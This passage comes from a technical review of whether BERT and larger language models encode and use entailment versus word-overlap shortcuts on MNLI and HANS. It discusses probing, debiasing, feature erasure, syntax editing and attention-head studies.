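Delbari and Pilehvar describe the plotted vectors as a flower with three petals, one for each MNLI label. The HANS vectors lie beneath the petals, mostly under the one for entailment. The head's boundaries run between the petals, so nearly all the HANS vectors fall on the same side. The division between entailed and non-entailed HANS pairs runs through the middle of this group, where the head has no boundary.

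The Stress Test gives the clearest evidence that the right answer can remain in the representation when the model gets it wrong. Adding "and false is not true" to every hypothesis lowers the head's accuracy from 84.4% to 56.0%. A probe that fits a new boundary still reaches 80.1%, only two points less than on unmodified MNLI. Since every pair gets the same phrase, the phrase cannot help the probe guess the label. It must therefore move the vectors across the head's boundaries while leaving the classes almost as separable as before.

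This result doesn't show what separates the classes. If BERT classifies ordinary MNLI pairs partly by shortcuts, the same shortcuts could separate the pairs after the phrase is added. The result shows that the head fails to use information that worked on MNLI, but that information need not reflect an understanding of entailment.

Studies of other shortcuts have reached similar conclusions by replacing the last layer of a network. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) reports that networks relying heavily on a shortcut often still represent the intended features well. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues tested this on six datasets in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022). In one, a network had to tell land birds from water birds, and most photographs showed the birds against a matching background. Accuracy on the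 worst group, such as water birds on land, rose from 68.8% to 91.1% when the researchers trained a new last layer on separate photographs with equal numbers from every group.

One of the six datasets was MNLI, where negation words in the hypothesis tend to go with contradiction. The researchers also trained networks with methods designed to prevent shortcuts. After they replaced the last layer, these methods beat ordinary training by no more than one or two points of accuracy on the worst group, on MNLI as on the other datasets. This suggests that ordinary training had produced vectors that were about as good. MNLI's sentences are natural, unlike those in HANS, but the shortcut is a negation word rather than a syntactic heuristic.

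A new last layer can also pick up the old shortcut. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied the method to medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* They found that it can improve accuracy on the worst group, but the retrained model remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

The misaligned head explanation closely resembles the Missed Connection Hypothesis, under which BERT extracts the syntax that HANS requires but doesn't apply it to inference. Min and colleagues thought that passives might be an exception, because extra training pairs hardly helped with them. The probe's score of 95.6% doesn't settle this. HANS has 2,000 passive pairs, half of them entailed, and a probe that guessed on all of these but got everything else right would still score 96.7%. Separate scores for each type of sentence would show whether the information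 about passives is missing.

### Entailment or sentence patterns?

The encoder never trains on HANS, but the boundary does. For two labels, the boundary has 769 adjustable numbers (one for each of the 768 dimensions, plus a constant), and the HANS labels determine all of them. Delbari and Pilehvar nonetheless write that their separability values reflect boundaries "already present" in the representation space rather than additional training.

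This matters because, as noted earlier, a probe trained on HANS can get the labels right just by recognizing the templates. Take these two passive pairs from McCoy and colleagues:

- "The authors were supported by the tourists." → "The tourists supported the authors." (entailment)
- "The senators were helped by the managers." → "The senators helped the managers." (non-entailment)

A probe can tell entailed passives from non-entailed ones by checking whether the premise and hypothesis begin with the same noun. If they do, the passive is non-entailed. In some other templates, the same first noun means entailment, as in "The artists avoided the actors that performed" → "The artists avoided the actors", but a probe trained on all the templates can learn a separate rule for each.

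A linear probe with this many dimensions can easily learn many such rules. McCoy and colleagues count 114 variations of their templates, including differences in the specific words that some templates use. If the vectors for each variation formed a tight cluster, a flat boundary in 768 dimensions could almost certainly separate the clusters by label, even if someone had assigned the labels at random.

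Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, labeled the numerical reasoning set with three rules that depend only on whether "more than" or "less than" occurs in the premise, in the hypothesis or in neither. The rules get 6,233 of the set's 7,596 pairs right, or 82%, without comparing any numbers. The 97.4% separability is therefore weak evidence that BERT can reason about quantities.

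Similarly, the DA model, which ignores word order, averaged about 81% on HANS after McCoy and colleagues trained it on MNLI plus pairs from all thirty HANS subcases. It did especially well on the constituent subcases, where words such as "unless" and "because" indicate the label.

The low separability on PAWS, the paraphrase dataset, also fits the template explanation. PAWS comes from scrambling the words of varied sentences, so a probe has no templates to recognize there. HANS, where separability is high, comes from thirty fixed patterns with one label each.

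The plots support Delbari and Pilehvar's claim better than the 95.6% does. They show the two HANS classes separated in only three dimensions, which capture about 77% of the variance. A plane can produce only 8,180 of the roughly one billion possible labellings of thirty points in three dimensions, so thirty template clusters would be unlikely to fall on the correct sides of a plane by chance. But the researchers judged this separation by eye. Reporting the accuracy of a boundary fitted in those three dimensions would make the argument much stronger.

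### Controls that could decide

| Control | Result that would favour entailment | Result that would favour templates | Closest published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give each template a random label | Accuracy far below 95.6% | Accuracy about as high | None known |
| Train on some constructions, test on others | Accuracy stays high | Accuracy falls towards 50% | 64%, with all of BERT retrained |
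| Use only surface features of the text | Accuracy far below 95.6% | Accuracy about as high | 81%, for the DA model |
| Probe BERT before fine-tuning | Accuracy far below 95.6% | Accuracy about as high | 61%, for BERT-large |

The most informative test would hold out whole constructions, but no one seems to have published one with a frozen encoder. In the nearest experiment, McCoy and colleagues retrained BERT five times on MNLI and HANS-like pairs, leaving out six of the thirty subcases each time. BERT had scored 100% when every subcase was in the training data, but it averaged 64% on subcases it had not seen. It got 100% of pairs like "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor" and "The senators ran" right, but only 3% of the matching entailed pairs with words like "because". A probe of frozen vectors might generalize better or worse than this, since training it leaves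 the encoder unchanged.

The held-out data must differ from the training data in more than its individual sentences. Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019), in *Diversify Your Datasets*, fine-tuned BERT on numerical reasoning and found that it did well on new sentences with numbers from the same range. When they trained it on numbers from 30 to 49 and tested it on other ranges, accuracy stayed below 70% even after 20,000 training examples. They suggest that BERT had mostly memorized pairs of numbers. A random split of HANS has the same weakness as a test on the same number range, because it puts sentence pairs from every template in both the training and test sets.

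The 61% for BERT-large before fine-tuning comes from Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux. It suggests that a probe cannot easily recognize the templates from the pretrained CLS vector. But fine-tuning may move information about the sentence pattern from other tokens into that vector, so a fair comparison should also probe those tokens before fine-tuning.

A model can score well on HANS without using syntax, even when the model itself was trained on HANS. *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (2022) describes a model fine-tuned on both MNLI and HANS that reached 93% accuracy on its test set. Changing the syntactic information in the model's vectors never shifted its predictions by more than one percentage point.

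### Why one study finds 96% and the other 72%

Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux also fitted linear probes to HANS, but their best model trained only on MNLI reached 72%. The two studies differ in several ways.

| | Delbari and Pilehvar | Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux |
|---|---|---|
| Model | BERT-base | BERT-large |
| MNLI pairs for fine-tuning | 392,702 | 16,000 |
| Labels in fine-tuning | 3 | 2 (no neutral pairs) |
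| Probe input | Premise and hypothesis | A question with "yes" or "no" added |
| Layer | Last | 23 of 24 |
| Examples for the probe | Probably about 30,000 | 2,000 per run, for training and testing |
| Probe accuracy on HANS | 95.6% | 72% |

The published results rule out model size and choice of layer as explanations for the difference between the two studies. Delbari and Pilehvar also checked BERT-large and found that separability remained strong, and the probe in the other study did worse at the last layer (67%) than at layer 23.

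The remaining explanations are inferences, because no one has changed these factors one at a time. The amount of fine-tuning is a likely cause. Both studies used five epochs, so the larger training set gave BERT about 25 times as many examples. Delbari and Pilehvar found that separability on HANS rose with training size, and even their smallest sample, 5% of MNLI, was larger than 16,000 pairs. Longer training might also help, as *When Does Meaning Backfire?* found that it improved the model's own answers on HANS.

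The missing neutral label probably matters as well. Most non-entailed HANS pairs are strictly neutral, and training without neutral pairs does little to teach a model to separate them from entailed ones.

The question format could lower the score in another way. Suppose that the vectors for the "yes" and "no" inputs are $h^+ = s + a$ and $h^- = s - a$, where $s$ is what they share. If the researchers gave the probe the difference between the two vectors, it would receive only

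$$h^+ - h^- = 2a$$

and everything in $s$ would cancel out, including any trace of the template that does not depend on the answer. If they gave it both vectors side by side, the probe could still use $s$. Their description does not settle which they did.

The number of probe examples could also explain much of the difference. A set of 2,000 includes fewer than 70 pairs from each HANS subcase, even before the researchers set some aside for testing, while a set of 30,000 could include up to 1,000 from each. The small sample cannot be the whole explanation, because 2,000 examples were enough for 86% on MNLI. But it would hurt a probe that has to learn thirty separate patterns more than one that needs a single direction for entailment.

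Researchers could test this with little compute by fitting the probe to 100, 1,000 and 10,000 HANS pairs in turn, using the BERT-base models with 95.6% separability. If a few hundred pairs were enough for high accuracy, the vectors would probably contain a prominent direction that separates the labels across templates. If accuracy kept rising with many thousands of pairs, the probe would more likely be learning the templates one by one.

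## Does the model use what a probe can read?

A probe can read information that the model never uses. Information is encoded in a vector if a probe can read it there, and the model uses that information if changing it changes the model's output. Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux, and Delbari and Pilehvar, read BERT's vectors without changing them, so their probe scores show only what BERT encodes. Other researchers have changed the vectors, the attention heads or the input text. Their results suggest that BERT's answers depend on word overlap, but also that BERT may need to detect overlap to classify HANS pairs correctly.

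### The same probe score for two different models

Suppose two models compute the same final vector of two numbers for each sentence pair but have different classifier heads. The first number is 1 for high word overlap and −1 for low overlap. The second is 1 if the hypothesis follows from the premise and −1 if it does not. The table gives each model's probability of entailment for a non-entailed pair with high overlap, before and after a researcher changes the first number to −1.

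| | Weights of the head | Original vector (1, −1) | Edited vector (−1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | (0, 2) | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Model B | (3, 1) | 0.88 | 0.02 |

A probe for overlap scores 100% on both models because their vectors are identical. Only Model B uses the overlap, and only the edit reveals this.

Most of the vector has no effect on a real head's output either. In Devlin and colleagues' design, the vector affects the three label probabilities only through the differences between the head's three rows of weights, so only two of the 768 directions in BERT-base's CLS vector matter. Changing the vector in any of the other 766 does not change the answer, but a probe can read all of them. Lasri and colleagues call an encoding functional if the model uses it, and spurious if a probe can extract it but the model does not use it.

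### Properties that cannot help with the task

Ravichander and colleagues showed that NLI models encode properties they have no reason to use. They built a training set from MNLI pairs in which both main verbs are in the past tense, so tense could not help a model predict the label. They made one similar set in which every subject is singular and another in which every object is singular. For comparison, they trained the same networks on random MNLI samples of equal size. The networks were older than BERT. One adds up word vectors, and the other three are BiLSTMs, which read each sentence in both directions.

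These are the probe's scores for the BiLSTM that averages its vectors over the sentence. Chance is 50%.

| Property | Training pairs | Probe accuracy, random MNLI sample | Probe accuracy, property held constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tense of the main verb | 69,652 | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Number of the subject | 102,452 | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Number of the object | 43,178 | 76.1% | 75.5% |

Across all four networks and three properties, holding the property constant never lowered the probe's accuracy by more than 2.6 points. The probe could not have memorized particular verbs or nouns, because the relevant words in its test data did not appear in its training data.

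Pretrained word vectors cannot explain all of this. When the networks started from random word vectors, the probe still read the properties with 61% to 71% accuracy, and accuracy again depended little on whether the property varied in training.

An artificial task showed the same effect more cleanly. The premise and hypothesis were strings of letters, and the premise entailed the hypothesis if both began with the same letter. Ravichander and colleagues inserted the letter "c" into a random half of the strings, where it carried no information about the label. A probe still detected the "c" with accuracy well above chance. When they gave the network smaller vectors, the probe's accuracy fell, but the network's accuracy on the task stayed the same. A network with spare capacity apparently keeps information that the task doesn't require.

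Unlike these properties, word overlap predicts the label in MNLI, so using it can make a model more accurate. The experiments therefore don't rule out that BERT uses overlap, but they do mean that we should expect a probe to score well on overlap whether or not BERT uses it.

### Overlap in models trained to resist it

Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, found that training a model to resist a shortcut usually makes the shortcut easier for a probe to read. If probes could read only the shortcuts a model uses, this training should make them harder to read. They trained linear probes on BERT's CLS vector to detect whether a premise-hypothesis pair fits the lexical overlap or subsequence heuristic, and whether its hypothesis contains a negative word such as "no" or "never". Each probing set had equal numbers of pairs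 with and without the feature.

The debiasing methods they studied use a second, weak model that learns the shortcut. One method, debiased focal loss, gives each training example the loss

$$-(1 - p_b)^\gamma \ln p_m$$

where $p_m$ and $p_b$ are the probabilities that the main model and the weak model give the correct label. With $\gamma = 2$, an example that the weak model gets right with a probability of 0.9 has a weight of 0.01, while one to which it gives only 0.2 has a weight of 0.64. The main model therefore learns mostly from examples on which the shortcut fails. Another method, product of experts, multiplies the two models' probabilities during training, so the main model gains little by repeating what the weak model already predicts.

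Mendelson and Belinkov used compression to measure how easy a feature is to read. Compression is the length of the labels' code without a probe divided by its length with one, so a higher number means the feature is easier to read. The debiased models in the table used a very small BERT as the weak model.

| Model, fine-tuned on MNLI | Overlap: compression | Right on non-entailed lexical overlap pairs | Subsequence: compression | Right on non-entailed subsequence pairs |
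|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT with random weights | 1.4 | – | 1.4 | – |
| Pretrained BERT, no fine-tuning | 1.9 | – | 1.9 | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.2 | 39% | 3.2 | 7% |
| Product of experts | 3.6 | 64% | 3.9 | 13% |
| Debiased focal loss | 4.9 | 74% | 4.7 | 58% |

Ordinary fine-tuning made overlap easier to read, as one would expect if BERT had begun to use it. But the model that did best on HANS had the most readable overlap. Strengthening the debiasing by increasing $\gamma$ also made the features easier to read. The change was fairly specific to the shortcuts, since probes for nine ordinary linguistic properties, such as tense and sentence length, generally showed only slight differences between debiased and normally fine-tuned models.

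Two of seven debiased models on SNLI were exceptions to this pattern, doing better on HANS than the ordinary model even though overlap was harder to read from their representations. Mendelson and Belinkov report a positive correlation between robustness and readability in six of seven combinations of dataset and feature, but each correlation comes from only six to eight models, and none would be statistically significant at the 5% level by itself. The finding that debiased models usually keep the shortcut readable is better supported than the claim that more robust models make it more readable.

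One plausible explanation is that a model has to detect high overlap even to avoid the shortcut. The rule "if the words are the same, check their order" requires the overlap feature just as much as the rule "if the words are the same, predict entailment". A probe for overlap gives the same result in both cases, so its score can't be used to rank models by how much they rely on the shortcut.

### Erasing a feature

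The direct way to test for use is to remove the feature and see whether the model's answers change. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this by training a linear probe for the feature and flattening the vectors along the probe's direction. If $\theta$ is the probe's weight vector, the new vector is

$$h' = h - \frac{\theta \cdot h}{\lVert \theta \rVert^2}\,\theta$$

They then trained another probe on the altered vectors, removed its direction too, and repeated this until no linear probe could do noticeably better than guessing the most common label. The rest of the model runs as usual on the final vectors. In the two-number example, removing the direction $\theta$ = (1, 0) turns (1, −1) into (0, −1). Model A's probability of entailment stays at 0.12, and Model B's falls from 0.88 to 0.27.

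Removing any information may damage a model, so the method needs controls. One control removes the same number of random directions. Another gives the model the correct value of the erased property and retrains the layers above. This should restore performance if the erasure removed nothing else.

Elazar and colleagues applied the method to BERT's last layer and measured how accurately BERT could still predict words. Before this, its accuracy was 94%.

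| Erased property | Probe accuracy before erasure | Directions removed | Word prediction after erasure | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76% | 738 | 7% | 12% |
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92% | 264 | 62% | 90% |
| Named entity type | 94% | 133 | 83% | 93% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% | 36 | 94% | 94% |

A probe identified the starts of phrases with 85% accuracy, but erasing this information did not hurt the model's performance. Across the six properties in the study, probe accuracy was essentially uncorrelated with how much erasing the property affected performance.

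The first row shows a weakness in the method. Removing 738 of 768 directions leaves very little of the vector, whatever those directions encode. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment and found that random removal did even more damage than erasing the grammatical relations. They then tried two more precise methods that remove only one direction per class. Mean projection uses the differences between the classes' average vectors, and LEACE provably removes all linear information about the property. Word prediction fell to 79% with mean projection and 87% with LEACE, while random removal left it at about 94%. BERT seems to use grammatical relations to predict words, but the effect is about 7 to 15 points rather than 87.

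In NLI, erasure can also miss information that the model uses. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues, 2023) used sentence pairs in which one noun phrase replaces another. The label depends only on how the two phrases are related, for instance whether one is more general, and on whether the context preserves or reverses the direction of inference. "I saw a dog" entails "I saw an animal", but "I didn't see a dog" does not entail "I didn't see an animal".

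The main model was a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on MNLI and on further examples of this kind, and it was right on about 80% of the pairs. Probes could read both features from its CLS vector. Erasing either feature, or both, changed the model's accuracy by less than half a percentage point. By the usual reasoning, the model uses neither feature, even though these features determine the answer.

Rozanova and colleagues then erased the entailment label. The probe's accuracy fell from 78% to 41%, but the model's fell by only 1.6 points. A purely linear head could not have stayed this accurate, because it would itself be a linear probe with 78% accuracy. RoBERTa's standard head has a hidden layer, so it may extract the label in a way that linear probes miss. Rozanova and colleagues suspect that the vectors are highly redundant and that erasing a feature with two or three classes removes too little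 of them. They got more sensible results by keeping only the directions that the probes had selected. Accuracy then recovered faster for the label, and for the two features combined, than it did with random directions.

Erasure is most informative when the task is impossible without the feature. Lasri and colleagues chose subject-verb agreement because BERT cannot choose between "goes" and "go" without representing whether the subject is singular or plural. Erasing number impaired agreement, so BERT uses an encoding that a linear probe can find. They also found that BERT encodes number along different directions for nouns and verbs. Similarly, a direction for word overlap found in one token's vector may not be the one BERT uses elsewhere.

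### Editing syntax in NLI models

Instead of erasing a feature, a researcher can change its value. Tucker, Eisape and colleagues used this approach in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*. They trained a probe $p$ to predict a sentence's parse tree from BERT's vectors $z$. Then they chose an alternative parse $s'$ and moved the vectors in small steps towards it:

$$z' \leftarrow z' - \eta\,\nabla_{z'} L\big(p(z'), s'\big)$$

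Here $L$ measures how far the probe's output is from the alternative parse, and $\eta$ is the step size. The remaining layers then run on the edited vectors. If the model uses the syntactic information that the probe reads, its answer should change to fit the alternative parse.

The edit can fail if the vectors contain the same information twice, since the probe may use one copy and the model the other. Tucker and colleagues found this redundancy in an NLI model. The first half of each vector contained an estimated 2.3 nats (a unit of information) about the words' positions in the parse tree, the second half 2.7, and the whole vector only 2.8. They therefore hid a random part of every vector while training the probe, which forces it to use all the copies. Edits made with these dropout probes changed the answers of a BERT model fine-tuned for question answering, while edits made with ordinary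 probes had little or no effect.

The same edits barely changed predictions in NLI. The researchers tested a BERT fine-tuned on MNLI and the BERT mentioned earlier, which was fine-tuned on both MNLI and HANS. They used ambiguous premises such as "The person saw the keys in the cabinets which are green" with the hypothesis "The keys are green." The predicted probabilities never moved by more than 1%, whichever parse they inserted and however much of the vector they hid in training. They also inserted the correct parse for 486 HANS examples, such as the premise "The doctor near the actor danced" with the hypothesis "The actor danced." The first model stayed at about 50% accuracy and the second at about 99%.

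Tucker and colleagues conclude that these models may not use syntax. The same method worked on the question-answering model, and this supports their conclusion because that model also started from BERT and reads two texts at once. For the model trained only on MNLI, the result is also what we would expect if it used the lexical overlap heuristic.

But the tests were not very sensitive. Both models classified every ambiguous example as entailment, whether or not the researchers had edited the vectors. If the probability they assigned was near 1, even a substantial effect would be hard to see. For example, an edit that lowers the log-odds of entailment from 7 to 5 lowers the probability only from 99.9% to 99.3%. Reporting log-odds would avoid this problem.

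The HANS test could hardly have detected whether the second model uses syntax, because its accuracy was already 99% and inserting the correct parse could not noticeably improve it. Inserting a wrong parse and checking whether accuracy falls would be more informative. The first model's failure to improve is also ambiguous. If its vectors already contained the correct parse, as the Missed Connection Hypothesis holds, the edit would have changed them very little.

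The edit also changed only the premise's vectors. By the middle layers, the hypothesis and CLS tokens may already carry information about the premise's structure, which the edit does not change. The evidence therefore suggests that the MNLI model makes little use of syntax on such sentences, but it is much less informative about the model trained on HANS.

### Tests of the overlap shortcut itself

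Editing the text avoids the problem of finding the right direction. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava had one language model rewrite MNLI pairs to remove a surface feature without changing the correct label. A program confirmed that the feature was gone, and a second language model checked the label. In a manual audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 had kept the correct label. *UNMASK* counted a feature as used if removing it lowered the probability of the associated label significantly and by more than three points.

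BERT used nine of the ten features tested, and RoBERTa used six. Both used all three versions of word overlap. The only feature neither used was "always" or "every" in the premise together with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, although this strongly predicts contradiction in MNLI. In a control test of BERT on film reviews, where the features were sentiment words, none of the features passed.

This is the most direct evidence that models fine-tuned on MNLI rely on overlap, but rewriting a sentence to lower its overlap also changes other things about it. When several features occurred together, the edits removed them all, so the measured effect is an upper bound on each feature's own effect.

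Ravuru and Srivastava also used LEACE to erase the directions of the features that had passed. BERT's accuracy on MNLI fell by about 15 points, and the erasure did not make it usefully more robust. BERT may have lost shortcuts it depended on, or the erased directions may also have carried legitimate information about entailment. Comparing this loss with the loss from erasing random directions would rule out general damage, but could not separate these two explanations.

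In *The Heuristic Core*, Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) looked for the parts of BERT that compute the shortcut. They studied its attention heads, the components in each layer that determine which other tokens a token takes information from. They searched within one BERT fine-tuned on MNLI for smaller networks that still gave nearly the same answers when the output of each removed head was replaced with its average. They ran the search from 12 random starts at each network size.

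With half of the components removed, the smaller networks stayed within three points of the full model on MNLI. Their accuracy on non-entailed HANS pairs such as "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The actor ran" ranged from 4% to 50%. With 70% removed, the networks still scored 74% to 76% on MNLI but got almost all non-entailed HANS pairs wrong. Nine attention heads, which Bhaskar and colleagues call the heuristic core, remained in every network of both sizes, and four of them attend mainly to words that occur in both sentences.

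If the core only produced the shortcut, removing its heads from the full model should improve accuracy on non-entailed HANS pairs. For several heads, removal lowered accuracy instead.

| Removed from the full model | MNLI | Subject and object swapped | Prepositional phrase | Clause after "if" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83.3% | 86.7% | 73.5% | 33.0% |
| An average head outside the core | 83.2% | 86.2% | 73.1% | 33.5% |
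| Layer 4, head 0 | 82.9% | 45.4% | 41.8% | 21.2% |
| Layer 10, head 10 | 81.5% | 84.7% | 72.2% | 41.1% |
| Three core heads in layers 2 to 4 | 80.4% | 3.6% | 11.1% | 20.1% |

Bhaskar and colleagues infer that BERT first learns simple features such as overlap and later adds heads that build on them to get harder cases right. This fits the finding that overlap is easier to read in debiased models. They also found that five of the nine heads belong to the core of a BERT fine-tuned to recognize paraphrases, and suggest that these heads may already detect overlap before fine-tuning. Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux's conclusion that the heuristics are absent from pretrained models could still be right, because a model can detect overlap without treating it as a sign of entailment.

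The last row of the table shows that, without the three heads, the model labels over 96% of the swapped pairs "entailment". If these heads supplied BERT's evidence for entailment, removing them should have made that answer less common. Either other components also detect the overlap, or the damaged model answers "entailment" by default. Accuracy on the entailed halves of the same constructions would help distinguish a general bias from a loss of information.

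Removing the three heads together also lowered the score on swapped pairs by 83 points, more than the 76-point total from removing each one alone. Testing one component at a time can miss such interactions. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) examines this problem for activation patching, which replaces a component's activation with a value from another input. In 171 of 185 runs on three language models, patching two components at once made the predicted interaction between them more than ten times as visible.

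Amplifying the attention heads that process syntax has had a small effect on accuracy. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) identified attention heads in Gemma 3 1B that help link a displaced word to its original position, as in "What did the doctor see?" Multiplying their activations by 1.5 raised accuracy on HANS from 52.3% to 54.9%, and multiplying them by 0.8 lowered it to 51.6%. This suggests that the model makes some use of these heads, but accuracy stayed close to chance.

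### What an intervention on overlap would have to show

A researcher can test whether a model uses the overlap feature that a probe reads by editing that feature and measuring how the model's predictions change. The researcher must first find the feature's direction using MNLI pairs in which overlap and entailment vary independently, because otherwise the edit would also change the representation of entailment. If the model uses the feature, lowering it in high-overlap pairs should reduce the predicted probability of entailment, and raising it in low-overlap pairs should increase that probability. Both effects should be clearly larger than those of equally large edits in random directions.

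The edit should also leave other information intact, so a probe for entailment, tested on pairs with balanced overlap, should do as well after the edit as before. If the edit doesn't change the model's answers, the researcher should check whether a new probe can still read the original overlap from the edited vectors or from other tokens. If it can, the model may be using another copy of the overlap information.

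HANS alone cannot provide this test at the last layer because every HANS pair has complete overlap. The overlap feature therefore only adds the same constant to every pair's score, as it does for a probe trained on HANS. With a linear head and two labels, the edit lowers every pair's log-odds by about the same amount, which is equivalent to moving the decision threshold, as Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues did. Accuracy on HANS can improve only if the model already gives entailed pairs higher scores than non-entailed ones. Otherwise, the edit replaces errors on the non-entailed half of HANS with errors on the entailed half, even if the model relies entirely on overlap. The change in log-odds is therefore a better measure than accuracy.

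The edit could do more at earlier layers, because later layers might respond to lower overlap by using other information. If the edit improved the ranking of HANS pairs, and didn't just shift all their scores, that would be evidence that the overlap feature had been suppressing a better answer. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) reports similar suppression in language models, which can process negation but often fail on it because shortcut mechanisms in later layers outweigh this ability.

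## Do the findings hold for large language models?

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of probe accuracy on MNLI and HANS in a large language model, so the main probing result remains untested for these models. Other findings partly hold. Prompted large language models do better on HANS than BERT does, but those fine-tuned on MNLI can still show BERT's pattern of errors. Probes can also recover entailment labels from large language models when their written answers are poor.

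### Scores on HANS

Most people use a large language model by prompting it, which means describing the task in words without changing the weights. The prompt may include a few solved examples (few-shot) or none (zero-shot). *When Does Meaning Backfire?* tested GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, with zero-shot prompts. *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles* (Sun, Kan and colleagues, 2025) prompted three models with public weights. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned two smaller ones on part of MNLI.

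| Model | Method | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Fine-tuned | 84% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | Zero-shot | 91% | 82% |
| Qwen3 235B | Zero-shot / few-shot | 86% / 89% | 76% / 80% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Zero-shot / few-shot | 83% / 84% | 74% / 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Zero-shot / few-shot | 73% / 76% | 66% / 70% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fine-tuned | 92% | 70% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Fine-tuned | 93% | 72% |

There seem to be no published HANS scores for the strongest models of 2026. GPT-4o already scored higher than the 2019 crowd workers, who averaged 76%.

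A higher HANS score does not always mean better inference. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* also reports that giving GPT-4o a graph of each sentence's meaning raised its HANS score to 87% but lowered its MNLI score to 75%. The researchers found that the graphs exaggerated small differences between the sentences, so GPT-4o answered "non-entailment" more often, which helps on the half of HANS that models usually get wrong.

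On HANS, Gao and colleagues' fine-tuned Llama got 99.9% of the entailed pairs right but 39.2% of the non-entailed pairs, and their Qwen got 99.2% and 45.1%. BERT-base got 97.7% and 32.4% in Delbari and Pilehvar's study. The larger models have about 70 times as many parameters, yet they make the same kind of error only slightly less often. This is despite Gao and colleagues training only small added weight matrices, a method that Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux thought might weaken the shortcuts.

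Fine-tuning also seems to help Llama much more on MNLI than on HANS. After fine-tuning, Llama scores 70% on HANS, no higher than with three MNLI examples in the prompt, while its MNLI score is 16 points higher. This comparison is rough because it combines two studies with different prompts, and Gao and colleagues may have merged neutral with contradiction when scoring MNLI.

Telling a model which rule to follow helps a little. Gao and colleagues wrote one description of the right approach to the task and one of a misleading approach, and fine-tuned the models with the loss

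$$L = L_0 + \lambda\,(L_+ - \gamma L_-)$$

Here $L_0$ is the ordinary loss, and $L_+$ and $L_-$ are the losses when the prompt includes the right or the misleading description. Training therefore rewards correct answers under the right description and discourages them under the misleading one. Accuracy on the non-entailed half rose to 47.5% for Llama and 50.3% for Qwen. With only the right description added to the training prompts, accuracy was 42.3% for Llama and 43.4% for Qwen.

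Newer models can still fail when several cues point the same way. Sun and colleagues built 6,000 pairs with five features that each push models towards "entailment", including high word overlap and words such as "might". Claude Opus 4.7 got 61% right and GPT-5.1 got 56%, and reasoning before answering added only one or two points. The labels are debatable, though. A third of the pairs count as neutral because the premise uses a unisex name such as Alex and the hypothesis says "he", and many readers would assume that "he" is Alex. But missing only these pairs would give a score of 67%, so both models must have missed others too.

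### Fine-tuning and other test sets

Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the OOD [out-of-distribution] Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*, found that fine-tuning on an NLI dataset raises accuracy on that dataset but substantially lowers it on others. The preprint, *How to Improve the Robustness of Closed-Source Models on NLI* (2025), gives detailed results for models fine-tuned on SNLI and tested on eleven other datasets, which do not include HANS. The few-shot figures below are calculated from the differences that the preprint reports.

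| Model | SNLI training pairs | SNLI | Six harder sets | Five easier sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-large (encoder) | about 550,000 | 93.1% | 48.4% | 79.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 10,000 | 92.6% | 65.9% | 81.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10,000 | 92.5% | 59.6% | 79.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini, few-shot | none | 85.0% | 64.8% | 83.0% |

Stacey and colleagues classed a set as harder if the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini scored below 70% on it. This grouping alone would make the few-shot version look relatively good on the harder sets and relatively bad on the easier ones. The few-shot version did better on both groups, so the grouping cannot explain the result. Fine-tuning on more data raised accuracy on SNLI further but not elsewhere.

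Shortcuts are a plausible cause of the loss, but a model also learns its dataset's labelling conventions during fine-tuning. SNLI's annotators usually assumed that both sentences described the same photo, so they could label two incompatible events a contradiction. On a dataset without that assumption, the same label may be wrong even if the model interprets both sentences correctly.

A model's HANS score also does not reliably indicate how it will score on other test sets. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* fine-tuned two families of open models, OPT and OLMo 2, on up to 128 examples of MNLI or SNLI. After training on 128 MNLI examples, the largest OPT and OLMo 2 models scored similarly to each other on MNLI (89% and 87%) and on HANS (59% and 62%). But on PAWS, the set of scrambled paraphrases, OPT scored 49% and OLMo 2 scored 67%. Chance is 50% on every set.

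Scores on two test sets can rise together simply because the model is getting better at the task. To remove this effect, the researchers measured accuracy at many points during training and predicted each out-of-distribution score from the in-distribution score at the same point. They then correlated what was left over:

$$e_t^{d} = s_t^{d} - f^{d}(s_t^{\text{in}}), \qquad \rho^{d_1,d_2} = \mathrm{corr}(e^{d_1}, e^{d_2})$$

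Here $s_t^{d}$ is the accuracy on test set $d$ at step $t$, and $f^{d}$ is the fitted prediction. A positive $\rho$ means that when the model does better than expected on one set, it tends to do so on the other. For the same two sets, the correlation could be positive in one model and negative in another, with no clear trend by model size or training set. The study used only three training runs per model and very little fine-tuning data, so the correlations might be steadier after full fine-tuning.

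### What changes in a prompted decoder

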